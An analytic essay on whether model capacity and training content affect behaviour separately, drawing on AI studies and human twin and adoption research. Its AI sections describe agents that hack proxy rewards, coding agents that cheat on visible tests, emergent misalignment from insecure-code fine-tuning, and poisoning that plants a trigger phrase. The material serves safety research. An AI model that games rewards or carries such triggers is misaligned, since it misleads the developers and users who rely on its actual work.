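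In one of the Riverraid tests, greater capacity helped. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long and shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. However, a few agents found a bug that let them stop the plane at the start of the level and survive without playing.

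The researchers also increased capacity in other ways. When they let the cars in the traffic simulation control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infections gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one.

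These failures would be hard to catch in advance. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, so a developer who checked whether they usually agreed would have found nothing alarming. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted agent. Each of their three detectors had an AUROC below 0.6, little better than guessing, on at least one of five tests.

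These experiments held the reward function fixed but not the training content, because the agents, like AlphaZero, learned from the results of their own actions. They show that a reward function that works with a small network can fail with a large one, but not how much of the difference comes from the larger network learning more from the same experience.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Recent studies of language models mostly find less reward hacking in stronger models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of several sizes that answer questions about images, using the same sets of rewards and data for each size. Larger models hacked less, and a better reward reduced hacking further. The lowest rate was still high, at 11.9 percent, for a model with 32 billion weights trained with the better reward on clean data.

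*SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on long projects. The agents could see one set of tests, while a hidden set checked whether the finished software handled realistic uses. Almost all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger agents had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but even the best had some gap. In the coding example above, the stronger agents would be approaching skill 4, where a correct program scores as well as a trick.

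The pattern is less clear in *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of coding agents. More capable reasoning models from Anthropic hacked less, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate when the problem was ambiguous. The test had only nine ambiguous problems, so this exception could be due to chance. Hacking rates showed no significant trend over time, and *EvilGenie* leaves open the possibility that hacking is moving to harder tasks rather than disappearing.

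*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports that possibility. It tested five leading models in text-based games with built-in opportunities to cheat, and most models cheated more as the games got harder. We would expect this from the coding example, since a learner uses the trick when it can find the trick but not the honest solution. Better models will cheat less on the same tasks, but people use them for harder work, so cheating in practice may not fall.

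Reward models, which score other models' answers, don't reliably improve with size either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion weights. Each had to choose between a sound answer and one that exploited a common weakness in such scoring. Their average rates of choosing the sound answer ranged from 68 to 84 percent, and the 20-billion-weight model did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion, in most test categories. If developers enlarge the model they are training, a larger scorer may not keep up.

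Apart from the study of image questions, these comparisons don't isolate capacity, because the models came from different developers or generations and so differed in their data and safety training. Most of them also measure whether a finished model exploits a flawed task in use, whereas Pan and colleagues measured whether a model learns to exploit a flawed reward during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this distinction. A finished model can cheat less because its developers trained it not to, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a more capable learner would respond to the original flawed reward.

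### Emergent misalignment in larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein trained models of different sizes on exactly the same examples of insecure code, and the larger models tended to become more misaligned. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and it rose to 0.90 when they used reckless medical advice instead of code.

The trend in the code experiment depends heavily on a few large models. Only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned consistently, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone might account for the correlation. GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in which larger models were, if anything, less misaligned, though that result wasn't statistically significant.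 Both findings could hold if size matters only above some threshold, but there are too few large models to tell a threshold from a peculiarity of two or three model families.

Size is only part of the explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same insecure code. Both had the same architecture and 671 billion weights, but one had received further training after pretraining. That version lost an average of 3.74 points in alignment, while the base version lost 1.82. The difference probably comes from their starting weights, although two runs of each is a small sample.

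The effect of size also depends on the data. Chua and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, found that training on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 misaligned about 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 percent for the 8-billion-weight version. Insecure code had no such effect on the larger model. Switching from code to medical advice therefore raised the larger model's rate by about 42 percentage points and could have raised the smaller model's by at most 9, a difference of at least 33 points. A developer who tested the medical data only on the small model would have greatly underestimated its risk for the large one.

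### A few bad examples

People who vet data will miss some bad examples, so it matters whether a larger model learns more from the ones they miss. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on datasets in which at most 2 percent of the examples were bad. Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias. For hidden flaws in code, the trend was in the same direction but wasn't significant.

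The political bias case is the most relevant to premise 5 because it involved no attacker. It represented a well-meaning developer who tries to collect balanced news articles but ends up with slightly too many from one side. The same mistake did more damage in a larger model.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example. If so, premise 5 is true and is itself the cause of the problem, since a model that learns more from each example also learns more from the flawed ones. They also suggest that larger models might lose their safety training more easily. One of the eight model families, Google's Gemma 2, showed the reverse trend, with its larger models less affected. This may be because the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable rather than because the large ones were unusually robust.

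In another study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found almost no effect of size. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included a small number of malicious documents, written to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but about 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

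The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the final effect at every model size was more than four times their threshold for success, so a difference in sensitivity would have been hard to see. Producing gibberish is much simpler to learn than a political bias, and small models may learn simple behaviours as easily as large ones. Souly and colleagues' largest model was also much smaller than Bowen and colleagues' largest.

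Neither study supports the idea that a large model will average out a few bad documents. Souly and colleagues' result also means that a fixed standard of vetting can become inadequate as models grow. Suppose a developer's filter misses 100 bad documents that all push a model towards the same behaviour. If the developer then collects 20 times as much text of the same quality for a larger model, the filter will have the same error rate but miss 2,000 such documents, well above 250.

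### Truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that the largest language models of the time were generally the least truthful. It tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions, on subjects such as health, law and politics. The best model answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do worse if models learn false answers from their training text, because a larger model is better at imitating that text, including its mistakes. They thought that training with a different objective was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making models larger.

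In 2023, McKenzie et al. and Wei et al. documented tasks on which models got worse with size, then improved at still larger sizes.

A more exact version of this claim appeared in May 2026, but the evidence for it is weak. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that each family of models has a critical size. Below it, models become less truthful as they get better at reasoning, and above it truthfulness and reasoning improve together. The preprint has a single author, who also uses it to promote his own diagnostic software. Most of the families he details have three to eight models, and the critical size ranges from 0.12 billion to 7 billion weights, which makes it easy to find a turning point by chance.

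Some of Amin's main evidence also doesn't support the claim. He reports an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.989) between reasoning and truthfulness below the critical size. But that figure covers all eight Pythia models, including two well above the Pythia family's supposed critical size of 3.5 billion weights. He also used the OLMo models to set the boundary between the two regimes, then counted their position on the boundary as independent confirmation.

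Amin found no decline in some families trained on carefully selected data, such as Microsoft's Phi models. If that holds up, better data can remove the harmful effect of size, which would help the case for vetting. But those families differ from the others in more than their data, as he acknowledges in one comparison between generations of Qwen. For now, the safest conclusion is the one from 2023, that truthfulness can fall and then rise with size.

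### Consistent and random errors

Capacity may also change the kind of mistakes that a system makes. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. One model gives the answer 13 every time, while another alternates between 7 and 13. Both are always off by 3, so both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's errors are consistent, like those of a system pursuing the wrong goal. The second model's errors are scattered around the right answer. Statisticians separate the two with the formula:

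`error = bias² + variance`

The first model has a bias of 3 and no variance. The second has no bias and a variance of 9.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. They gave models each task at least 30 times, including science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent ones on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy.

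Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards a target. Larger networks got closer to the target, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

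This is reassuring about one kind of danger, but not about flawed rewards. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious flaws of that kind. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. As capacity grows, the first part and the variance may both shrink towards zero. The flaw in the objective doesn't shrink, so it would eventually account for most of the remaining error. The large networks that parked their cars on the slip road were already failing in this consistent way.

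Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, or random error, in proportion to the number of answers. It did not change the bias, which comes from mistakes the model makes every time. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### What predicts the effect of capacity

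The results fall into three groups, and the nature of the flaw explains much of the difference between them.

| Test | Effect of more capacity | What was wrong with the reward or data |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed in traffic (Pan and colleagues) | Harm | Blocking a car scored better than merging |
| Slightly biased or harmful data (Bowen and colleagues) | Harm in most model families | Up to 2% bad examples |
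| Insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Harm, mainly in very large models | Every example had the same flaw |
| Imitation of web text (Lin and colleagues) | Harm in early models | The text contained misconceptions |
| Survival without shooting (Pan and colleagues) | Help | Good flying also earned the most points |
| Long coding projects (*SpecBench*) | Help | Visible tests were incomplete, but good software passed them |
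| Questions about images (*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*) | Help | The reward was partly unreliable |
| Malicious documents (Souly and colleagues) | No clear effect | A fixed number taught one simple behaviour |
| Scoring of answers (*HARVE*) | No clear effect | Models differed in their data and training |

The best predictor of how added capacity changes behaviour seems to be whether the intended behaviour also gets the highest score. If it does, as with the coding projects, a more capable learner can score well honestly, but if something else scores higher, a more capable learner is more likely to find it. Task difficulty also matters, because even a sound objective may lead to cheating if the learner can't find the honest solution. For flawed datasets, the risk depends on whether the larger model learns more from the bad examples, which is more likely when the bad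 behaviour is too subtle for a small model to learn.

These rules fit results that were already known, so they need testing on new cases. They also don't explain some results, including Gemma 2's reverse trend and the three proxies in Pan and colleagues' experiments where larger networks made little difference.

Neutrality is false as a general claim, since capacity changed behaviour for better or worse in most of these tests. Premise 5 is more defensible if it means only that larger models learn more of whatever the data and reward teach. But on that reading, a small model's safety doesn't guarantee a large one's unless the content and reward are free of flaws that only the large one would pick up. A developer can look for such flaws by training models of several sizes and watching for a decline. In the traffic simulation, though, every network below the critical size merged normally, so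 a developer who trained only those sizes would have seen no decline.

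## Ability and upbringing in humans

Developers can compare two networks by training them on exactly the same data, but psychologists cannot give two children exactly the same childhood. They instead study twins and adopted children to estimate the contributions of genes and upbringing. Upbringing also includes things that are not training content. A poor diet, for example, may affect how well a child learns without teaching the child anything.

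### How twin studies divide variance

Identical twins have almost the same genes, whereas fraternal twins share about half of the genetic variants on which people differ. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes probably explain the difference. The usual method, the ACE model, divides the variation in a trait into three parts. A is the additive effect of genes, and its share of the variation is the trait's heritability. C is the common or shared environment, which is whatever makes children from the same home alike. E is everything else, including luck, illness, friends that only one twin has, and errors in measurement. If r is the correlation between twins, the simplest estimates are:

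`A = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)`

`C = 2 × r fraternal − r identical`

`E = 1 − r identical`

If identical twins correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins at 0.5, genes account for 60 percent of the variation, the shared environment for 20 percent and everything else for 20 percent.

Like the variance shares that Lewontin criticised, a heritability estimate applies only to the population in which it was measured, as Turkheimer stresses in *Missing Heritability Revisited*. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Heritability* that the number of arms a person has can have low heritability even though genes build arms, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents.

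The simple twin model also assumes that genes have the same effect in every home, which excludes the interaction that matters for separability. Suppose genes make half of all children bold and half timid, and half of all homes are strict and half lenient. Bold children thrive only in strict homes, and timid children only in lenient ones. Identical twins raised together always turn out alike, so their correlation is 1. If fraternal twins have the same temperament three times out of four, their correlation is 0.5. The formulas then attribute 100 percent of the variation to genes and none to the home, even though moving any child to the other kind of home would change whether that child thrives.

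Studies of twins raised apart would reveal this mistake, because with an interaction this extreme, identical twins placed in random homes would be no more alike than strangers. Identical twins raised apart are in fact much alike in ability and personality, so such an interaction can't be typical. Byrnes also cites an adoption study by Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2020), in which the effects of biological and adoptive parents on education were additive. This is good evidence, but only for education and within the range of homes that adoptive parents provide.

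### Current estimates

Tucker-Drob, Briley and Harden (2013), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Cognition Across Development*, attribute about 50 to 70 percent of the variation in cognition to genes. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* gives 50 to 80 percent for IQ. The share rises as children grow up. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013), in *Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development*, examined this pattern in 11,500 pairs of twins and siblings. For adult personality, Byrnes attributes about half of the variation to genes, almost none to the shared environment, and the rest to the catch-all category E.

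Studies that measure DNA directly give lower figures than twin studies. Researchers add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, then test how well it predicts a trait. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, an essay on the dispute, such methods have usually explained about 10 to 20 percent of the variation in traits for which twin studies suggest at least 50 percent. The scores for personality and depression explain less than 5 percent.

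Byrnes thinks the twin estimates are roughly right. In his view, current DNA studies miss many of the variants that affect IQ, and genes affect personality largely in combination, which a sum of separate effects can't capture. The dispute is unresolved, but resolving it wouldn't show whether upbringing has the same effect on different children, because heritability could be 20 or 60 percent with or without an interaction between genes and upbringing.

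### Why parenting seems to have small effects

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that people can learn their preferences from experience even though adult personality depends so little on parents. He thinks a child starts with an essentially untrained model of the world and no learned preferences, but with an innate reward function that differs slightly from person to person. Learning then leads each person towards habits of thought and action that suit their own reward function.

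Byrnes argues that parents don't control what a child learns. They can't see inside the child's head, so their praise often fails to reward what they mean to encourage, and the child may not enjoy it. He imagines a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding. The child might get that reward 3,000 times a day, immediately after each thought, but a parent's praise only a few times a day.

Learning also continues after childhood. Adults meet new people, change jobs and partly choose their own surroundings, so they have time to discover habits that suit them better than the ones they grew up with. This would explain why genetic influence increases with age. Continued learning also fits rapid cultural change. Most American women stopped breastfeeding within a generation in the mid-twentieth century, which would be surprising if people kept the habits they were raised with.

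Byrnes allows that some early lessons persist, such as regional accents and some phobias. A commenter on his essay objected more broadly that there are so many possible ways to live that a lifetime may be too short to escape one's starting point. Byrnes shows that small effects of parenting are compatible with learning from scratch, but they are only weak evidence for his theory, because a brain with many built-in preferences could produce them too.

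### Upbringing outside the usual samples

Twin and adoption studies cover a narrow range of homes. Adoption studies, for example, include few very poor homes because very poor parents can rarely adopt. Byrnes therefore applies the finding that parents have small effects only to fairly common middle-class ways of raising children. Adoption from a poor country into a rich one does raise adult IQ, and severe malnutrition or extreme neglect can cause lifelong harm. Something nearly every family does could also be essential and still explain none of the variation between people.

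Even within the usual range, some outcomes depend heavily on the home. A person's native language is the clearest example, since its heritability is zero worldwide. Byrnes reports that the shared environment strongly affects religious affiliation and which political party people identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. Growing up in a Catholic home may determine whether someone calls themselves Catholic, but not how strict or forgiving they will be. This fits the knowledge thesis better than the disposition thesis, because upbringing has its clearest effects where a child has to learn a local convention, like the vocabulary that Drexler thought no learner could guess.

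### Family income and the heritability of IQ

Researchers can test for interaction by asking whether genes have the same influence in rich and poor homes. Turkheimer, Haley and colleagues (2003), in *Socioeconomic status modifies heritability of IQ in young children*, studied 319 pairs of American seven-year-olds, many of them living near or below the poverty line. Socioeconomic status was a score that combined the parents' education, occupation and income. Dividing the families at the median gives these results:

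| Families | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower status | 0.68 | 0.63 | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| Higher status | 0.87 | 0.51 | 72% | 15% | 13% |

In poor families, fraternal twins were almost as alike as identical twins, so genes seemed to matter little. A statistical model using the exact status scores estimated that the influence of genes was close to zero in the poorest families.

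The genetic share could fall without any interaction, just because poor homes differ more from each other. Turkheimer and colleagues therefore estimated the amount of genetic variation in IQ points, and found that it increased with status. On a norm-of-reaction graph, the lines for different genotypes would spread apart as homes improved. But the sample was small for this purpose, and the interaction wasn't statistically significant for verbal IQ. Status also isn't purely environmental, since parents' genes can affect their education and income.

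Later research found a smaller effect, and only in some countries. *Large Cross-National Differences in Gene × Socioeconomic Status Interaction on Intelligence* (Tucker-Drob and Bates, 2016) combined 14 studies with 24,926 pairs of twins and siblings. The American studies showed a moderate effect, while those from Western Europe and Australia showed none or the reverse. *Does social class affect intelligence only in America?* (Thompson, 2015) quotes the American estimate, which is that the weight on genes rises by 0.074 with each standard deviation of family status. Suppose the weight is 0.64 in an average family. It would then be about 0.49 in a family two standard deviations below average and about 0.79 in one two above. The genetic variation is the square of the weight, so it would rise from 0.24 to 0.62, on a scale where the total variation in IQ is about 1.

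In *The Tucker-Drob Bates Meta-analysis*, Turkheimer replied to people who read the meta-analysis as a refutation of his 2003 study. He wrote that his study had the largest effect, but that the average American effect stayed above zero when it was excluded. He is right about that, although the true effect is probably much smaller than the one he first reported.

Other American evidence is mixed. In *Evidence for the Scarr–Rowe Effect on Genetic Expressivity*, Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues (2021) found a very small interaction between a polygenic score and parents' education in 9,546 older Americans. They also describe a study by Figlio and colleagues (2017), which found no interaction in a very large sample of younger Americans but lacked data on which twins were identical. The effect may have weakened over time, or it may always have been small.

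In the British study *Socioeconomic Status (SES) and Children's Intelligence (IQ)*, Hanscombe, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2012) found that family status changed the influence of the environment on children's IQ but not that of genes. *Phenome-wide heritability analysis of the UK Biobank* also found no effect of deprivation on the heritability of cognitive traits, though its participants were middle-aged or older and took only brief tests.

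Tucker-Drob and Bates suggest that better healthcare and welfare protect poor children in Western Europe and Australia from some of the effects of poverty (Association for Psychological Science, *Poverty Dampens Genetic Influence on IQ, in the US*). This is plausible but untested, and these countries differ from the US in many other ways.

A more recent Dutch study, *Interaction of family SES with children's genetic propensity* (Ghirardi, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2024), points towards the opposite interaction. It used polygenic scores to predict seven educational outcomes, from school grades to adult education. In 39 of 42 analyses, the scores mattered less for children with high-status parents. One possible reason is that well-off parents pay for tutoring when a child struggles. But only seven of these 39 results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and three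 after a stricter one. The analyses also drew on overlapping groups of people, so the results aren't independent.

*Aetiologies of basic biliteracy difficulties in Hong Kong Chinese children* found, in one sample, that as family status rose, genes contributed more to whether a child was a high achiever in reading and writing and less to whether a child had difficulties.

IQ points are a fairly arbitrary scale, and changing the scale could remove an interaction in which the lines spread apart without crossing. The difference between countries is harder to explain this way. If the tests are comparable, a scale that made the effects add up in the United States would create an interaction in countries that now show none. Whether better homes help all children equally therefore seems to depend on the society as well as on the children. Similarly, two AI models that respond alike to a change in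 fine-tuning data under one training procedure may respond differently under another.

### Children who respond less to discipline

Children with callous-unemotional traits show little guilt or concern for other people's feelings. They may be the closest human example of learners with unusual drives, since other people's distress seems to affect them less.

In 1997, Wootton and colleagues studied parenting and conduct problems, such as aggression and stealing, in children aged 6 to 13. Ineffective parenting was associated with more conduct problems only in children without marked callous-unemotional traits. Children with these traits had many conduct problems whether the parenting was good or bad. However, the study measured parenting and behaviour without changing either, so it can't show that parenting caused the difference. Difficult children may provoke harsh parenting, which is how Byrnes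 would explain the finding that adoptive parents are harsher towards callous children.

Hawes and Dadds (2005) provided a better test by teaching the same methods to all the parents of a group of young boys with conduct problems. The parents learned to reward good behaviour and to punish bad behaviour with time-out, a short period away from other people and activities. Boys with callous-unemotional traits responded less to time-out than the other boys and showed less emotion during it, but they were not at the same disadvantage when their parents used rewards. This resembles the experiments with rats, in which the effect of a punishment depended on what the animal was ready to learn from it.

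These traits can also change. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits*, a review, describes a trial with 66 families in which psychopathy scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations after parent training at home. The reduction was still 0.89 standard deviations 20 months later. These before-and-after figures may overstate the effect, because families often seek help when problems are at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. But the trial also compared the training with ordinary services, and the traits fell more where mothers became less harsh and more consistent. If the change in parenting caused the improvement, upbringing partly shapes the trait that affects how a child responds to later discipline, much as pretraining shapes how a model responds to fine-tuning.

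### The MAOA gene

The best-known claim that a single gene interacts with upbringing concerns MAOA, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down chemical messengers in the brain. Caspi and colleagues (2002) studied a group of men from Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed from birth to age 26. Childhood maltreatment was more strongly associated with later antisocial behaviour in those with a low-activity version of the gene. Men with that version who had been maltreated made up 12 percent of the group but accounted for 44 percent of its violent convictions.

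Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed results. Byrd and Manuck (2014) combined 27 studies and found the interaction in men, but Haberstick and colleagues (2014) found none in an American sample much larger than the original one. A review by Duncan and Keller (2011) gives further reason to distrust this whole area of research. In studies of interactions between single genes and environments in psychiatry, they found that 96 percent of first reports were statistically significant, compared with 27 percent of attempted replications. A gap that large suggests that journals mostly published first reports when they were positive, and that many of those were flukes.

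The MAOA interaction may be real, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence against separability. Interactions are harder to detect than average effects, so an early report of one is more likely to be a fluke. The history of the MAOA finding is also a reason for caution about some of the newer results on language models, which often rest on one or two training runs.

### Ability and political reasoning

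None of these studies tests whether more capable people draw different lessons from the same information. Kahan and colleagues tried to test this with 1,111 American adults in an experiment published in 2017. Some participants saw invented results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 percent of the other patients, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number.

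As expected, people with better numerical skills were more likely to interpret the skin-cream results correctly. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. In this group, highly numerate people were much better at finding the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Their answers also divided more along political lines than those of less numerate people.

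Kahan and colleagues propose that people check a conclusion more carefully when they dislike it. People who like the obvious answer accept it, but those who dislike it look for a mistake, which numerate people are more likely to find. Greater ability would then make people more accurate in one case and more divided in another, depending on what they wanted to believe.

Replications have cast doubt on this finding. Kahan and Peters defended it in 2017 against reports that it hadn't replicated, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Even if the original result holds, it doesn't show that numeracy itself causes polarisation, because numerate people may also follow politics more closely and start with firmer opinions. For now, it's safer to say that numerical ability doesn't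 reliably protect people from political bias than that it makes the bias worse.

### Intelligence and cooperation

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found a more encouraging effect of ability. They gave people an intelligence test and, without telling them, split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. People then played games repeatedly with a partner from their own group. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

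Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 4 points a round, mutual cheating earns each 2, and cheating a cooperative partner earns 5. After each round, there is a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 4 = 16 points each. If one cheats from the start and the partner then stops cooperating, the cheater gains a point in the first round but loses more later, and can expect a total of 5 + 3 × 2 = 11.

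The two groups behaved similarly at first, but the higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more over time. Intelligence had a strong effect only in games where players had to weigh a short-term gain against a long-term loss. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also increased cooperation, but their effects soon faded.

This fits the pattern in machines, where added capacity tends to help if the intended behaviour also earns the highest score. Cooperation was more profitable in these games, and intelligent players were better at finding that strategy or sticking to it. The experiment doesn't show that they were kinder. If cheating had been more profitable in the long run, the same ability might have led them to cheat more. Intelligence also wasn't randomly assigned, so something else that goes with high test scores could explain part of the difference.

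### Applying the human evidence to machines

Humans' drives are much more alike than those of AI systems could be. Nearly everyone dislikes pain and wants food and company, so the reward function differs only slightly between the people in studies of ordinary families. People also differ much less in capacity than language models do, since some models have thousands of times as many weights as others.

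This makes the absence of an interaction in people weak evidence about machines. By Lewontin's reasoning, response lines that look parallel over a narrow range can diverge or cross outside it. Finding an interaction is more informative, because if children as alike as these boys respond differently to the same discipline, very different learners probably can too. AI systems won't necessarily differ in the same ways, since the human differences come from particular genes and experiences that machines don't share.

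However, the small effects of parenting don't mean that training an AI system has small effects too, because developers have more control than parents. They can choose the reward function, adjust the learner's weights after every example and start again from a saved copy. If they also freeze the model's weights before release, it can't drift away from its early lessons the way Byrnes thinks grown children do.

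## When the learner chooses its own training data

Premise 6 of the argument for separability is that the trainer chooses the content. This is true of a fixed dataset. A developer who fine-tunes a model on 1,000 medical scans can look at every scan before training starts, and any other learner trained on that dataset would receive the same scans. But if a model searches the web for its own training material, the developer can't check it all beforehand, because nobody knows yet what the model will find.

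When learners choose their own training data, two that start in the same place with the same instructions can end up with different content. Replacing one learner with another may therefore change both which pages the system gets and what it learns from a given page. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the learner from the effect of the data, a difficulty psychologists have long had in studying children.

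### How people shape their own experience

Scarr and McCartney (1983), in *How People Make Their Own Environments*, proposed that genes affect development partly by directing experience. They described three ways in which a person's genes and environment become correlated:

- **Passive:** parents who love reading may pass on genes that help with reading and also fill the house with books.
- **Evocative:** parents may read more often to a toddler who enjoys it.
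- **Active:** an older child who likes books may go to the library alone.

Passive correlation is compatible with premise 6, because the parents still choose the child's surroundings. In the other two cases, the child's behaviour helps determine what the child learns from.

Active correlation probably matters more as children grow up and can choose their own friends and hobbies. *From observational to dynamic genetics* suggests this as a likely reason why the heritability of intelligence rises with age, from 41 percent in early childhood to 66 percent in young adulthood in one analysis of 11,000 pairs of twins. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that people also differ in what they pay attention to. So two pupils in the same lesson can learn from different parts of it.

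### How a small advantage grows

Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, used this kind of feedback to explain a paradox about IQ. Identical twins raised in different homes grow up with similar IQs, which suggests that the environment matters little. Yet in many countries, people were scoring 9 to 20 points higher than the previous generation, too fast a change for genes to explain.

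In a summary of the paper, Flynn and Dickens (2001) illustrate the feedback with basketball. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays a little better, so the child enjoys the game and plays more. The child improves with practice and eventually joins the school team, which has professional coaching. A small genetic advantage has become a large difference in skill, mostly through practice and coaching.

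The simplest version of the model has two equations, with everything measured as a difference from the average:

`ability = starting advantage + b × environment`

`environment = c × ability`

Here b is how much a better environment improves ability, and c is how much greater ability improves the environment. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

`ability = starting advantage / (1 − bc)`

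If bc = 0.5, a starting advantage of 5 points improves the environment enough to add 2.5 points, which then add another 1.25, and so on until the gap settles at 10. If bc = 0.8, it settles at 25. If bc is 1 or more, the gap keeps growing. *What is g?* (Dickens, 2007) extends the model to many abilities. A small advantage in one skill can get a person into a demanding environment that improves their other skills too.

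The starting advantage has to last, though. If it disappears after the gap has reached 10 points, the gap halves in each later round, to 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. Flynn and Dickens use this to explain why the benefits of enrichment programmes fade after children leave them. Genes have a large effect in such a loop because they stay with a person for life, while a good teacher or a helpful neighbour may stay for only a year or two. A lasting change across a whole society can have a large effect for the same reason, which is how they explain the gains between generations.

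### Why neither factor can take the credit

Suppose genes directly raise the scores of half a population by 2.5 points and lower the scores of the other half by 2.5. With bc = 0.5, the environments that people end up in add another 2.5 points in the same direction, so everyone finishes 5 points above or below average. The variance is 5² = 25. The direct effect of genes accounts for 2.5² = 6.25 of this, and the effect of the environment accounts for another 6.25. The remaining 12.5 arises because good genes and good environments go together, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

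A twin study would attribute all 25 to genes, because identical twins would always finish with the same score. But giving everyone the same environment would close half the gap, while removing the genetic difference would close all of it. If we measured each factor's importance this way, the two shares would add up to 150 percent.

Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, discuss how to classify such cases. In a well-known thought experiment, a country refuses to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair then go with poor reading, and the usual methods would attribute the entire effect to genes, although many people would blame the country. Lynch and Bourrat compare this with an imaginary gene that makes children like the smell of books, so that they spend more time reading. They argue that the two cases have the same causal structure and that both effects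 should count as genetic, because both begin with a genetic difference. This rule is consistent, but an effect that counts as genetic can still be changed, since the country could let red-haired children go to school. Someone trying to control a learner therefore needs to know which changes would break the loop, and can't work that out from the size of each factor's share.

Critics objected that if genes cause environments, nobody can separate their effects. In *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, Dickens replied that the same loop should also multiply environmental changes unrelated to genes, and that researchers can test this with standard methods.

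*Evocative effects on the early caregiving environment of genetic factors* (Austerberry, Fearon and colleagues, 2024) found only half of the loop in a study of 561 adopted American children. It used their birth parents' intellectual and academic performance as a rough measure of the children's genes. Because adoptive parents raised the children, passive correlation couldn't explain the results. When the birth mother had done well, adoptive mothers tended to be slightly warmer towards the child at ages 6 and 7, and adoptive fathers at age 7. But this warmth didn't explain any of the genetic effect on the children's language or schoolwork. In terms of the model, c was above zero but b was effectively zero, so there was no multiplier effect. The main analysis covered only parental warmth, and seven-year-olds have little freedom to choose their surroundings, so the feedback could still be strong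 in other parts of life or at later ages.

### Data that come from the learner's own behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) determines which situations it learns from. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a left-hand route that takes 10 minutes and a right-hand route that takes 6. It starts out expecting 9 minutes on the left and 12 on the right, and always takes the route it expects to be faster. It goes left, learns that the trip takes 10 minutes, and keeps going left because 10 is less than 12. After 1,000 trips, it still has no data on the right-hand route.

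A second robot has the same expectations but picks a route at random on one trip in ten. It soon discovers that the right-hand route is faster, so most of its records are of that route. The two robots collect different data even though the town and the reward are the same. More data normally reduce a learner's influence if they help to answer the question, but the first robot's policy prevents it from ever collecting such data.

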